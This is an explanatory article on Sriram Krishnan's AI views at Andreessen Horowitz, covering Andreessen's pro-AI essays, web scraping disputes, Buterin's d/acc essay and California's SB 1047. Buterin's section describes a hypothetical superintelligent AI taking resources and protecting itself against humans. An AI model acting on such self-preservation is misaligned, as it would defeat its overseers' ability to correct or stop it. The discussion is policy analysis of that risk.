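# Sriram Krishnan's views on AI while at Andreessen Horowitz, 2023–2024

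## Krishnan's role at Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's case for AI

Sriram Krishnan, born in Chennai in 1984, is an American technology executive and investor. He was a general partner from 2021 to 2024 at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. Before joining the firm, he managed products at Microsoft, Facebook, Snap and Twitter. Andreessen welcomed him in *Sriram Krishnan* (2021), crediting him with work on Facebook's advertising network and Twitter's home timeline and praising his optimism, which Andreessen thought critical in a business where most investments fail. Krishnan and his wife, Aarthi Ramamurthy, also hosted a technology podcast, The Aarthi and Sriram Show, which grew out of a talk show on the audio app Clubhouse. In November 2024 he confirmed that he was leaving the firm (Bloomberg, *Krishnan to Leave Andreessen,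 Talks With Musk on Future Role*, 2024), and in January 2025 he became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI.

According to Bloomberg, Krishnan invested in blockchain and consumer companies and worked on the firm's share of Elon Musk's $44 billion purchase of Twitter. AI was not his main area of investment. In 2023 he took charge of a16z's London office, its first outside the United States. Dixon (2023) explained in *Expanding to the UK* that the firm opened the office because it liked the British government's approach to crypto regulation. Crypto and AI did overlap, and the same announcement named a new investment in Gensyn, a British company that uses crypto methods to pool computers for training AI. A later biography at the Milken Institute gives the London office's focus as "AI and crypto", while an earlier one, PRAIRIE's *KRISHNAN Sriram*, mentions only crypto. Krishnan's colleague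 Martin Casado, a computer scientist, handled the firm's investments in AI infrastructure. According to a16z's *Martin Casado*, he leads the infrastructure practice and sits on the boards of AI companies such as Ideogram and World Labs. Krishnan therefore talked about AI as a product manager and a well-connected colleague of the firm's AI investors.

### The two camps of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, giving the public its first wide experience of a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Within months, the public had joined an older argument about the dangers of AI.

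One camp gave priority to existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. In May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had helped invent modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were selling the technology. Much of the camp's money came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members and funders give priority to AI risk. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange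 FTX, was among the donors until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. By then people could make careers in AI safety at universities, think tanks and AI companies.

The other camp wanted faster development. It included venture investors, startup founders and open-source programmers, people whose money and careers depended on AI companies being free to grow. Some called themselves accelerationists. Andreessen wrote the two texts they quoted most, which NonZero Newsletter, a critic of both, describes as motivational reading for that side of the debate.

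### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen published the first text, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. According to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, he wrote it because what he called a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. The essay, nearly 7,000 words long, sets out the benefits he expects, answers five common fears and ends with a plan. Its argument can be summarised in nine claims.

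1. AI will improve almost everything people care about. More intelligent people do better in nearly every part of life, Andreessen argues, and AI can add to everyone's intelligence. He expects a patient tutor for every child and an assistant for every scientist, artist and official. He also expects faster growth in productivity and wages, new medicines, and fewer deaths in war, because commanders will make better-informed decisions. Developing AI is therefore a moral obligation.

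2. AI will not kill us all. Andreessen calls this fear a "category error". Animals fight to survive because evolution shaped them that way, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and it has no goals because it is not alive. He adds that the people who hold the fear offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say how anyone would know that the danger was near.

3. AI will not ruin society with hateful or false output. Every platform has to restrict something, he concedes, and he gives child pornography as an example. But he thinks that a system of restrictions, once in place, keeps growing under pressure from governments and activists, as he believes it did on social media. Since AI will probably become the "control layer" for everything, he regards censorship of AI as the larger danger.

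4. AI will not take all the jobs. The contrary view rests on what economists call the lump of labour fallacy, the idea that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. When a machine raises output, prices fall, buyers spend what they save on other things, and the new demand creates new jobs. Workers who produce more can also command higher wages. If AI replaced all existing labour, Andreessen expects the same cycle to run again at a much higher speed.

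5. AI will not cause crippling inequality. The owner of a technology earns most by selling it to as many people as possible. His example is Tesla, which sold an expensive sports car first and used the money to develop cheaper models. He blames inequality on housing, education and health care, where he says government intervention keeps new technology out.

6. AI will help bad people do bad things. Of the five fears, this is the one he accepts. His remedy is to enforce existing laws, which already forbid every harmful use he has heard proposed, and to put AI to work in defence against hackers, biological weapons and terrorists. A ban would fail, because anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and papers, and enforcing it would take totalitarian surveillance.

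7. Rules made in the name of safety will protect the biggest companies. Andreessen borrows the economists' phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the history of Prohibition. The Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol for the good of society, and the bootleggers profited from the ban by selling it illegally. In AI, the Baptists believe in existential risk and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep rivals out. The bootleggers usually win, he says, and the result is regulatory capture, the shaping of rules so that they serve established companies. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, meant to tame the largest American banks, which have since grown larger.

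8. Open source AI should face no regulatory barriers whatever. People at a16z usually mean by this open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Andreessen values them as competition for the large companies, and because students can learn from them whatever their means.

9. The greatest risk is that China wins. In his account the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling populations and plans to export it. The United States should therefore push AI through its own economy as fast as it can.

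Claim 7 has lasted longest in policy debates. By July 2023, Andreessen was saying on a podcast that big companies want "a government-protected cartel", in which nobody can enter the AI business without fleets of lawyers and compliance staff (Fortune, 2023). The claim is about who gains from a rule and doesn't address whether the danger behind the rule is real. Andreessen acknowledges this when he says that the Baptists lose out even when they are right. Whether a rule favours large companies depends on what it requires and of whom, so the argument has to be made separately for each bill.

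Andreessen's essay depends more on claim 2, which is also the claim most open to criticism. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay critically, points out that the AI tutor of claim 1 is "infinitely compassionate", while the AI of claim 2 is only code and has no wants. He also notes that Andreessen promises to consider the fear of extinction on its merits, then spends most of his answer comparing the people who hold it to an apocalyptic cult. Jacobs himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so his criticism of the reasoning is harder to dismiss as the panic Andreessen describes.

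A defender can reply that "compassionate" describes the tutor's behavior and doesn't require feeling. This preserves claim 1 but weakens claim 2. If a program can behave compassionately without being alive, it can also pursue a goal without being alive, as a chess program pursues checkmate, and the argument for existential risk requires nothing more. Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis still stands and was reasonable, though he names no observation that would change his own mind either.

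His defenders rely more on history. Electric light, cars, radio and the internet all set off panics, and Andreessen refers readers to the Pessimists Archive, which collects such scares. Ben Thompson, who interviewed Andreessen for Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, said he generally agreed with him on AI but pressed him on it. Jacobs answers that we learn little from an archive of false alarms unless someone also counts the people who predicted harm and were right. Andreessen grants that many technologies have had bad outcomes, but fire, which can burn down cities, is almost the only example he gives.

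### "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

The second text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October 2023, is broader and angrier. Techno-optimism is the view that technological growth is the main source of human welfare and that people should speed it up. Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that technology is the only lasting source. He declares his belief in "accelerationism", which means deliberately speeding up technological development. His list of "patron saints" opens with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, two pseudonymous accounts that promoted the idea online. He also goes further on AI and its opponents than he had in June.

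10. Slowing AI down costs lives. AI could prevent deaths from many common causes, among them car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Anyone who delays it is responsible for the deaths it would have prevented, which Andreessen calls "a form of murder".

11. Techno-optimists have enemies. These are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", and he says that a campaign against technology has spread them for sixty years. Among the names he gives the campaign are existential risk, sustainability, trust and safety, tech ethics and risk management. He singles out the precautionary principle, the rule that society should hold a technology back until someone has shown it to be safe, and blames it for stopping civilian nuclear power. Monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture are on the list too, in keeping with claim 7.

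Claim 10 depends on claim 2. If AI cures diseases, delaying it does cause deaths, but rushing it could cause deaths too, and Andreessen's conclusion holds only if rushing would cause almost no deaths. The manifesto doesn't include an estimate of the deaths from either.

Reviewers mostly criticized the manifesto's tone and politics. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) found most of it a familiar statement of faith in technology but thought that Andreessen "jumps the shark" near the end. Andreessen denies being political or utopian, but Meyer (2023) rejects both denials in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The text supports Meyer, since Andreessen lists socialism and central planning among the enemies and looks forward to a world of 50 billion people or more in which as many prices as possible are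 effectively zero. OnlySky's *The blind, dangerous enthusiasm of a 'Techno-Optimist'* disputes the opening, where Andreessen complains of being told that technology destroys jobs and ruins the environment. It argues that nobody blames technology itself, only the people who use it selfishly.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a more damaging objection, against the economist Tyler Cowen. A reader's comment at Slow Boring sums it up as the "dial of progress" fallacy, the belief that progress is a single dial and that everyone must want to turn it either up or down. Claim 11 fits the description closely. Andreessen's list leaves out people who want more nuclear plants and quicker approval of medicines but also want somebody to test the largest AI models before release.

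James Pethokoukis defended the manifesto in his newsletter, Faster, Please!, in a piece titled *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*. He was answering articles in TechCrunch, Gizmodo and the Financial Times, which in his view treat the manifesto as blind faith in a problem-free fantasy world. He says these critics do not understand why almost everyone used to be poor and why that changed. He also quotes Andreessen's modest phrase about "doing the best fallen humanity can do". This is a good reply to anyone who doubts that markets and technology made people richer, but it does not answer the objection about the dial, because a person can accept that history and still think that one technology needs particular care.

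### The firm's financial interest

TIME observed that Andreessen had invested heavily in the future he was selling. It cited a count by The Information that a16z had backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. In 2024 a16z raised $7.2 billion, including $1.25 billion for infrastructure. It committed a further $1.7 billion to AI infrastructure in January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Andreessen Horowitz Investing Billions in AI Infrastructure Projects*. Pulse 2.0's *Andreessen Horowitz Raises $1.1 Billion Machine Age Fund* reports that it has since raised a fund of that size for chips, data centres and robotics. Rules that make AI more expensive to develop or expose developers to lawsuits would lower the value of many of these holdings. California's safety bill SB 1047, which Krishnan and Casado both opposed in 2024, was such a proposal.

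The newsletter Disconnect made the charge of self-interest within weeks of the June essay, and added that a16z had promoted crypto just as enthusiastically before that market fell. Jacobs applies claim 7 to Andreessen himself. Andreessen writes that anyone who takes a salary or a grant to stir up fear of AI is probably a bootlegger, but he never considers whether the same is true of an investor who gets richer as the fear subsides. One of his examples also looks weak. He links to a Stanford report as evidence of people "paid to attack AI", but according to Jacobs, the report was written by people who already worked at the university, and it found many benefits in AI along with some causes for concern.

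Andreessen partly answers this objection in the manifesto by citing the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of the value it produces, while the rest goes to society. If that holds for AI, the public has far more at stake in its success than a16z does. But the figure covers only benefits, and an investor's share of any damage can be even smaller than his share of the gains. A defender could add that bootleggers want barriers to entry, whereas a16z was asking for none. This does distinguish the firm from the chief executives in claim 7, but a fund that backs startups profits from the absence of such barriers much as a large company profits from their presence. The firm's interests do not refute the eleven claims, but they are a reason to look for evidence from people who do not stand to gain. The same caution applies to safety researchers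 whose grants depend on AI being considered dangerous.

The firm has continued to make the same case. Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, later described the core principle as regulating harmful uses of AI and leaving research and development alone, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. This restates claim 6 as a principle for legislation. In Andreessen and Rogan (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, Andreessen still expected the long-term effects of AI to be overwhelmingly positive.

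## What he wrote and said about AI in 2023

Krishnan wrote less about AI in 2023 than Andreessen did. He discussed it at some length in a July opinion column and a November interview, though their main subjects were social media and crypto. According to PRAIRIE, he also wrote regularly on Twitter and his own website, so the column and interview are only part of what he said that year.

### The New York Times column

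On 15 July 2023 the New York Times published Krishnan's column "You're Not Imagining It: Social Media Is in Chaos". He predicted that social media would split into a larger and more varied set of networks as people moved to decentralised services such as Farcaster, Bluesky and Mastodon, where no single company controls everyone's account. He thought the change could give users more power but warned that it could turn chaotic if nobody managed it carefully.

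Krishnan described AI in the column as one cause of the disorder. He wrote that large sites such as Reddit and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow were fighting back against AI models by "raising the castle drawbridge". The Diff's *AI Turns UGC into a PVP Zone* described the same events that month. Reddit had raised the price of its API, the channel through which outside programs read its posts, and Stack Overflow wanted AI companies to pay for its data. Twitter had begun to limit how many posts people could read. AI was one possible reason for Twitter's limits, but the company had also stopped paying its cloud bills earlier, and one of its cloud contracts ended on the day the limits began.

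The sites were reacting to the breakdown of an old exchange in which they let search engines copy their pages and got visitors in return. A program called a crawler copies the pages into an index, and the search engine links to those that match a user's search. Sites earn money from the people who click, through advertisements or subscriptions. Owners could ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages by listing them in a file called robots.txt, but most wanted the visitors. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, recalled in Slashdot's *Cloudflare CEO* that ten years earlier Google had sent a site one visitor for every two pages it copied.

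Chatbots let readers get answers without visiting the sites the information came from. A chatbot either answers from what it learned from pages its developer copied for training, or fetches a page when somebody asks a question and summarises it. Writers lose more than money, because many of them write to reach an audience. Schneier on Security's *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* (2024) contrasts search engines, which connect writers with readers, with LLMs, which put together answers of their own.

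Forums also face a problem that Vincent explains in *The paradox of reuse language models edition*, using Wikipedia and similar sites as examples. When other services reuse a volunteer site's material, fewer people visit the site, so it finds fewer new contributors. Vincent expected chatbots to make this worse than search engines had, because chatbots show fewer links and draw on more sites. If programmers stop posting questions on Stack Overflow because a chatbot answers them, the next chatbot will have fewer new answers to learn from.

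Krishnan called for "a fundamentally different mechanism" for sites and AI assistants to exchange value. He suggested "content alliances" and legal or technical ways to settle disputes over data. Without something like this, he wrote, people should expect "more raised drawbridges and more user protests". Thousands of Reddit forums had shut temporarily in June to protest the site's new API prices.

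This problem was not among the five fears about AI that Andreessen discussed in his June essay. Krishnan accepted that AI companies were doing real damage to other businesses, and that the market had not yet found a way to pay for it. But he was describing commercial damage, which a good contract could repair.

### What became of his remedies

Later figures support his diagnosis. Digital Leadership Associates cites a July 2025 Pew Research study in which Google users clicked a search result 8 percent of the time when an AI summary appeared and 15 percent when none did. Only 1 percent clicked a link inside the summary. Some of this gap may come from differences in the searches, since people asking a simple question need a website less than people looking for a shop.

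Flybridge's *The Internet is Closing*, an investor's analysis that draws on data from Cloudflare and the start-up TollBit, compares the pages a company copies with the visitors it sends back:

| Company | Pages copied for each visitor sent |
|---|---|
| Bing | 11 |
| Perplexity | 202 |
| OpenAI | about 2,000 |
| Anthropic | about 71,000 |

The highest numbers are partly due to bulk copying for training, which no reader asked for and which would send few visitors under any design. But a site owner who pays to serve those pages still gets almost nothing back.

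Large publishers did find a way to charge. Kantrowitz (2024) reported in *VC Says "Chaos" Coming for Startups, Ads, and Online Business* that OpenAI made deals with Vox and The Atlantic in May 2024. Founder Collective's *When Chat Replaces Search* also lists the German publisher Axel Springer, Reddit and Stack Overflow among the companies that have made deals with AI laboratories. So two of the sites that Krishnan had described as raising their drawbridges were soon selling access.

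Small publishers had less bargaining power. Big Technology reported that World History Encyclopedia's content appears in ChatGPT, but that its head, Jan van der Crabben, could not get OpenAI to answer his emails. He could imagine AI companies one day paying people directly to write training material, but this worried him because writers would then be "feeding the machine" and whoever controlled it would decide what readers saw.

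The legal route has been slow and has covered only part of the problem. In December 2023 the New York Times became the first major American media organisation to sue OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, according to Stratechery's *The New York Times’ AI Opportunity*. Stratechery's *Content and Community* observes that many other publishers have since come to hope the courts will save them. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading their books from pirate libraries. But the judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement compensated authors only for the piracy.

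Copyright is also a poor fit for this harm. Butterick points out in *AI scraping & “publicly available web data”* that an LLM could convey everything useful in an article in words different enough to avoid a charge of plagiarism, but the writer would still lose the readers.

Cloudflare's 2025 pay-per-crawl service, which lets a site charge AI companies for copying its pages, is the technical remedy closest to Krishnan's idea. In September 2025, Reddit and other web companies backed Really Simple Licensing, a standard way for a site to publish its terms for AI use. Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* doubts that such payments will help many people. Techdirt's archive holds more than 80,000 articles, but it is worth very little to developers because they train on billions of items. Techdirt expects the company that collects the payments to benefit more than the sites.

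Techdirt worries more about how the barriers affect everyone else. Reddit decided to block the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, because AI companies could read Reddit's posts there without paying. Many sites also block Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of the web have served academic researchers as well as AI developers. Some of Techdirt's readers replied angrily that crawlers were overloading small sites and running up their bills, and that owners had no other defence. Companies also have some reason to let crawlers in, because if they don't, chatbots may recommend their competitors.

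Krishnan was right that sites would want payment and would close themselves off if they did not get it. He was less right to present payment as the alternative to drawbridges, because a site can charge for access only if it can keep out those who don't pay. The new mechanism therefore needed more drawbridges. It also favours AI companies that can afford large licences, which is in some tension with what Krishnan said in London four months after the column.

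### The London interview

a16z opened its London office on 2 November 2023. That was the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the British government had gathered ministers, researchers and AI executives to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models. Krishnan gave an interview that month to Angie Lau of the crypto news site Forkast, published as Forkast's *Why a16z chose London for its first non-US office*. He praised the government for wanting Britain to be a centre for technology start-ups, and especially for Web3, the industry's name for internet services built on crypto. Founders, he said, mostly wanted to know "what the rules of the road are". He did not say what those rules should be for AI, and he did not mention the summit.

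Before a break, Lau promised to ask Krishnan about AI and "the perceived threat around it", and afterwards she remarked that AI was already displacing jobs. Krishnan addressed neither point and talked instead about concentration in the AI industry. He said LLMs cost so much to train that two or three companies had done most of the important work. He congratulated Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on that work, but thought nobody would want so few companies to control AI, "even if they're good people".

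His first remedy was crypto. He repeated a saying, which he thought might be Peter Thiel's, that AI is a centralising force and crypto a decentralising one. His example was Gensyn, a British company in which a16z had invested. Developers normally train an LLM on thousands of chips in one data centre, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Gensyn would instead pay many separate owners in crypto for the use of their computers. Krishnan said that his colleagues had spent that morning discussing which kinds of model could be trained this way, and that "maybe someday" the processor under a listener's desk could take part.

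His second remedy was open source. He agreed with Lau that Meta's Llama, an open-weight model, was a great example, and said such models let anybody with a laptop participate. They spread the use of AI but do less about the cause he had just named, the cost of training, because Meta still had to pay to train Llama before anyone else could download it.

Citing a post by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, Krishnan also said that people trust crypto because they can inspect it and sometimes prove mathematically that it works. He acknowledged that this is much harder with LLMs, and saw "a lot of cutting-edge work to be done" on interpreting them. This sets him a little apart from Andreessen, who had dismissed the fear of extinction partly because, he said, AI is code that people build and control. Krishnan drew no conclusion about safety, but a person who agrees that nobody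 can yet read these systems properly has less reason to be sure of that control. Publishing a model's weights helps researchers study it, but they still have to work out what those billions of numbers do.

### Buterin's "My techno-optimism"

Later that month, Buterin (2023) thanked Krishnan for "feedback and review" in *My techno-optimism*, an essay that deals directly with the danger from AI. He also thanked Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds much research on AI risk. Fortune (2023) described the essay, which is about 10,000 words long, as a response to Andreessen's manifesto.

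Buterin agrees with Andreessen on many points. He points to the rise in life expectancy over the past century, which even the two world wars barely interrupted, and says that delaying technology by a decade would cause a great many deaths. He thinks American regulators approve medicines too slowly. But he cares about the direction of progress as well as its speed. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty, and solar panels became cheap after decades in which people worried about the climate and paid for research. In his view, the manifesto's "techno-capital machine" would not have done this by itself.

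He then treats AI as an exception to the usual history of false alarms. Cars and telephones changed society, but AI is a new kind of mind that may overtake the human one. His argument for existential risk is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference, so a superintelligent AI would have reason to take resources and protect itself, whatever its final goal. Humans occupy those resources and pose a threat to it. Nobody knows how to give it a goal of caring for people that would hold up in unexpected situations. This directly answers Andreessen's claim that AI lacks the survival instinct that evolution gave animals, because having a goal is enough to give an AI a reason to protect itself.

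Buterin calls the argument speculative and says only that it is "worth worrying at least a little bit". He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 to 10 percent on average. He also fears harms that don't depend on extinction. OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and he thinks similar tools could let a very small elite watch and control a whole country, with robot soldiers that never refuse an order.

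His proposal is "d/acc", in which the d stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. People should speed up the technologies that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others. He gives examples in four areas:

- **Physical infrastructure:** supplies and communications that keep working in a war, such as satellite internet.
- **Biology:** cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics and vaccines that people can make locally.
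- **Computer security:** safer phones and browsers, and cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves without giving away their identity.
- **Information:** tools that help people with different politics to agree on what is true, such as the Community Notes on Twitter.

Buterin acknowledges that effective altruists had the essay's central idea first and called it differential technology development. Many people in both camps found the essay reasonable, but it is weaker on AI. Smog and the damage to the ozone layer were visible for years before anyone fixed them, and a superintelligent AI might not give people that long. AI may also favour attackers in some areas, since training a system to manipulate people is probably easier than training one to protect them from manipulation.

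Buterin concedes that defensive tools do not settle the question of superintelligence. He distrusts plans to put one global body in charge, and in all nine of his online polls, a majority preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly by any single group. He shares Krishnan's dislike of concentration but doubts that having many competing AIs would prevent it. Ethereum's developers tried to stop any one program from dominating their network, and the largest program's share fell from over 70 percent to under 45 percent only through deliberate effort. An AI that can improve itself might pull ahead too fast for anyone to restore the balance. Buterin would rather have people merge with AI, first through tools that keep a person involved at each step and later through links between brains and computers.

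Krishnan is named in the acknowledgements, so by November 2023 he was in contact with Buterin, who took these arguments seriously, and had probably read them in draft. This does not mean he agreed with them. Soares and Tallinn are on the same list, and Soares is far more pessimistic than Buterin. Buterin does not say what any of his readers told him. Crypto is enough to explain the connection, since Krishnan invested in the field and was already citing Buterin on it.

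## The argument against California's AI safety bill, 2024

Krishnan's fullest statement on AI from his years at a16z concerns California's SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024 to put safety duties and liability on the developers of the most expensive AI models. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

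### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027 these were models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (adjusted its weights with further data) took on a developer's duties only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would set the computing thresholds but could not change the dollar thresholds, which would rise with inflation.

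The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it
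- other grave harms of comparable severity

Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

The bill required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. The developer had to publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and similar details, and send a copy to the state's Attorney General, who could ask for the full version. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had to report any safety incident within 72 hours. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so Meta would not have had to shut down copies of a model that other people had downloaded.

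The bill required developers to take reasonable care, and the Attorney General could sue those who did not. If a violation caused death, injury, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could collect damages plus a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model that barely passed the cost threshold, the first penalty would have been at most about $10 million.

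### The episode with Casado

Krishnan and Ramamurthy released the podcast episode *SB 1047 passes the CA house* on 28 August 2024, minutes after the State Assembly approved the bill. They had recorded it with Casado the week before. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amendments on 19 and 22 August, so the text was changing that week, and Casado said he would describe the bill's spirit rather than its letter.

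Krishnan told listeners at the start that he was not a fan of the bill and thought it "quite harmful". He then spent much of the hour putting its supporters' case to Casado. He asked on their behalf, for example, why the state should not run some checks on the largest models in case one escaped its test environment or designed a neurotoxin. He also suggested, again on their behalf, that even a one or two percent chance of creating something smarter than people might justify precautions. He made most of his own arguments about regulation in two stretches near the end.

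The episode misdescribes the bill in several places. Casado said that a state entity would audit the models, but the auditors would have been private firms that the developers hired. He also said that the bill covered open-source models only when somebody spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, but the original developer of an open model had the same duties as any other developer once the model passed the main thresholds. Krishnan's "100 billion number" was a slip for $100 million, the figure he gave a moment later.

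Casado made a more important error in arguing that the bill would already discourage Meta from releasing open models because the company's training runs cost more than $100 million. The bill covered only models that also exceeded 10^26 training operations, and Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released that July. The bill would have applied to Meta's next generation of models at the earliest.

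### Light rules that grow

Krishnan's general objection was that nobody can predict where a regulation will end up. He compared regulation to a storyline in the TV series Game of Thrones, in which Queen Cersei gives power to religious zealots, expecting them to help her against her rivals. They take power for themselves and turn on her. He said he often gave this answer to people who called a rule lightweight.

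Supporters of SB 1047 called it lightweight. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it mostly asked developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. This doesn't answer Krishnan's worry about what a modest law becomes later. The bill did leave room to expand. The state agency would have issued new computing thresholds, binding audit rules and fresh guidance every year, all without another vote in the legislature. But the agency could not have extended the bill to models that cost less than $100 million to train, and the bill had weakened as it moved through the legislature. In August Wiener dropped a proposed enforcement division and replaced a duty of "reasonable assurance" with one of reasonable care.

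The comparison also applies to almost any law, including the ones Krishnan and Casado said they would accept, so it can't be used to tell which laws to reject. Waiting has unpredictable results too, because a legislature that acts only after a disaster may rush to pass a much harsher law. Wiener's case for the bill was that the state should act before a disaster.

### The lesson of GDPR

Krishnan's example of a rule that went wrong was GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Its authors had "very good intentions", he said, and wanted to stop large social media companies from abusing people's privacy. But Europeans now click through cookie notices that nobody reads, and the law helped those same companies because they could afford the lawyers. (The notices come partly from an older European directive.)

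Research on market concentration supports much of this. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after GDPR took effect, the sites were using 15 percent fewer of these companies, and market concentration had risen by 17 percent, largely because Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall effect faded by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), found that after the law about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have abused people's data, but that doesn't easily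 explain such a large fall in new apps.

It is less clear that SB 1047 would have worked like GDPR. GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, so a small firm has many of the same fixed costs as Google. SB 1047 exempted small developers. Krishnan raised this objection with Casado, asking why a startup founder should care about a law that only Meta, OpenAI and a few others would have to obey. Casado replied that he worked with private companies that would soon be training models expensive enough for the law to cover, though he admitted his view was biased. He described a company that had raised about $130 million as a fairly modest startup. But a company that can spend $100 million on computing for one model can also pay for a compliance team. The bill could have hurt smaller companies mainly by making large ones less willing to give their models away.

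The argument is a milder form of Andreessen's claim about regulatory capture. In Krishnan's account, the large companies benefit by accident, and he accused nobody of wanting a cartel. Casado, however, used Andreessen's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" when Ramamurthy asked who was behind the bill.

The companies' positions fit the theory poorly. OpenAI opposed the bill and said such rules belonged at the federal level, although the theory implied that it would welcome a barrier against its rivals. Anthropic, which had requested amendments and got several, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. It added that the bill's safety protocols resembled policies that it, Google and OpenAI had already adopted. Casado called the letter perhaps the most noncommittal possible. He also suspected that Anthropic would gain, because it spends heavily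 on safety and courts might hold everyone else to its standard.

### Safety plans as a weapon

Krishnan was similarly suspicious of the safety plans. He agreed that they looked harmless but said people could easily use them as a weapon. In a year or two, he said, somebody would compare the plans and announce that open-source developers were doing less work than the others. Their models would then be considered unsafe because of documents the developers themselves had submitted.

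This is his most specific argument, and the bill's text supports it more strongly than the evidence he gave. Under the liability section, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with comparably powerful models. This is the comparison he feared, and the one Casado feared in Anthropic's case. Open models would often have compared badly. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, suspend accounts and withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can do none of this once people have downloaded it, and users can train its safeguards away. An honest protocol for an open model would therefore be shorter, however careful the developer was.

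But the bill also said that no such comparison was conclusive. And if an open model cannot have a safeguard that prevents serious harm, a reader who notices its absence has learned something true. The fairness of the comparison depends on how much danger the missing safeguards would remove, which Krishnan didn't discuss. Without published plans, the public has to take developers at their word. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener praised the large laboratories' voluntary commitments but pointed out that nobody can enforce them.

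Krishnan again took a narrower position than Andreessen, who wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. Krishnan argued only that this requirement would become such a barrier.

### A "minor extremist school of thought"

Krishnan's last complaint was about where the bill came from. He said the lesson for him was that a "minor extremist school of thought" can almost become law because one person in power takes it up. Earlier he had compared the bill to something malevolent reaching into our universe from another, as in an H. P. Lovecraft novel. In his comparison, the other universe was the online argument between effective altruists and optimists, particularly the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone.

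He had a point about the bill's origins. One of its three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement. Casado traced the ideas to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the money to donors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. Opposition was also broad, including Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress, as well as the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun.

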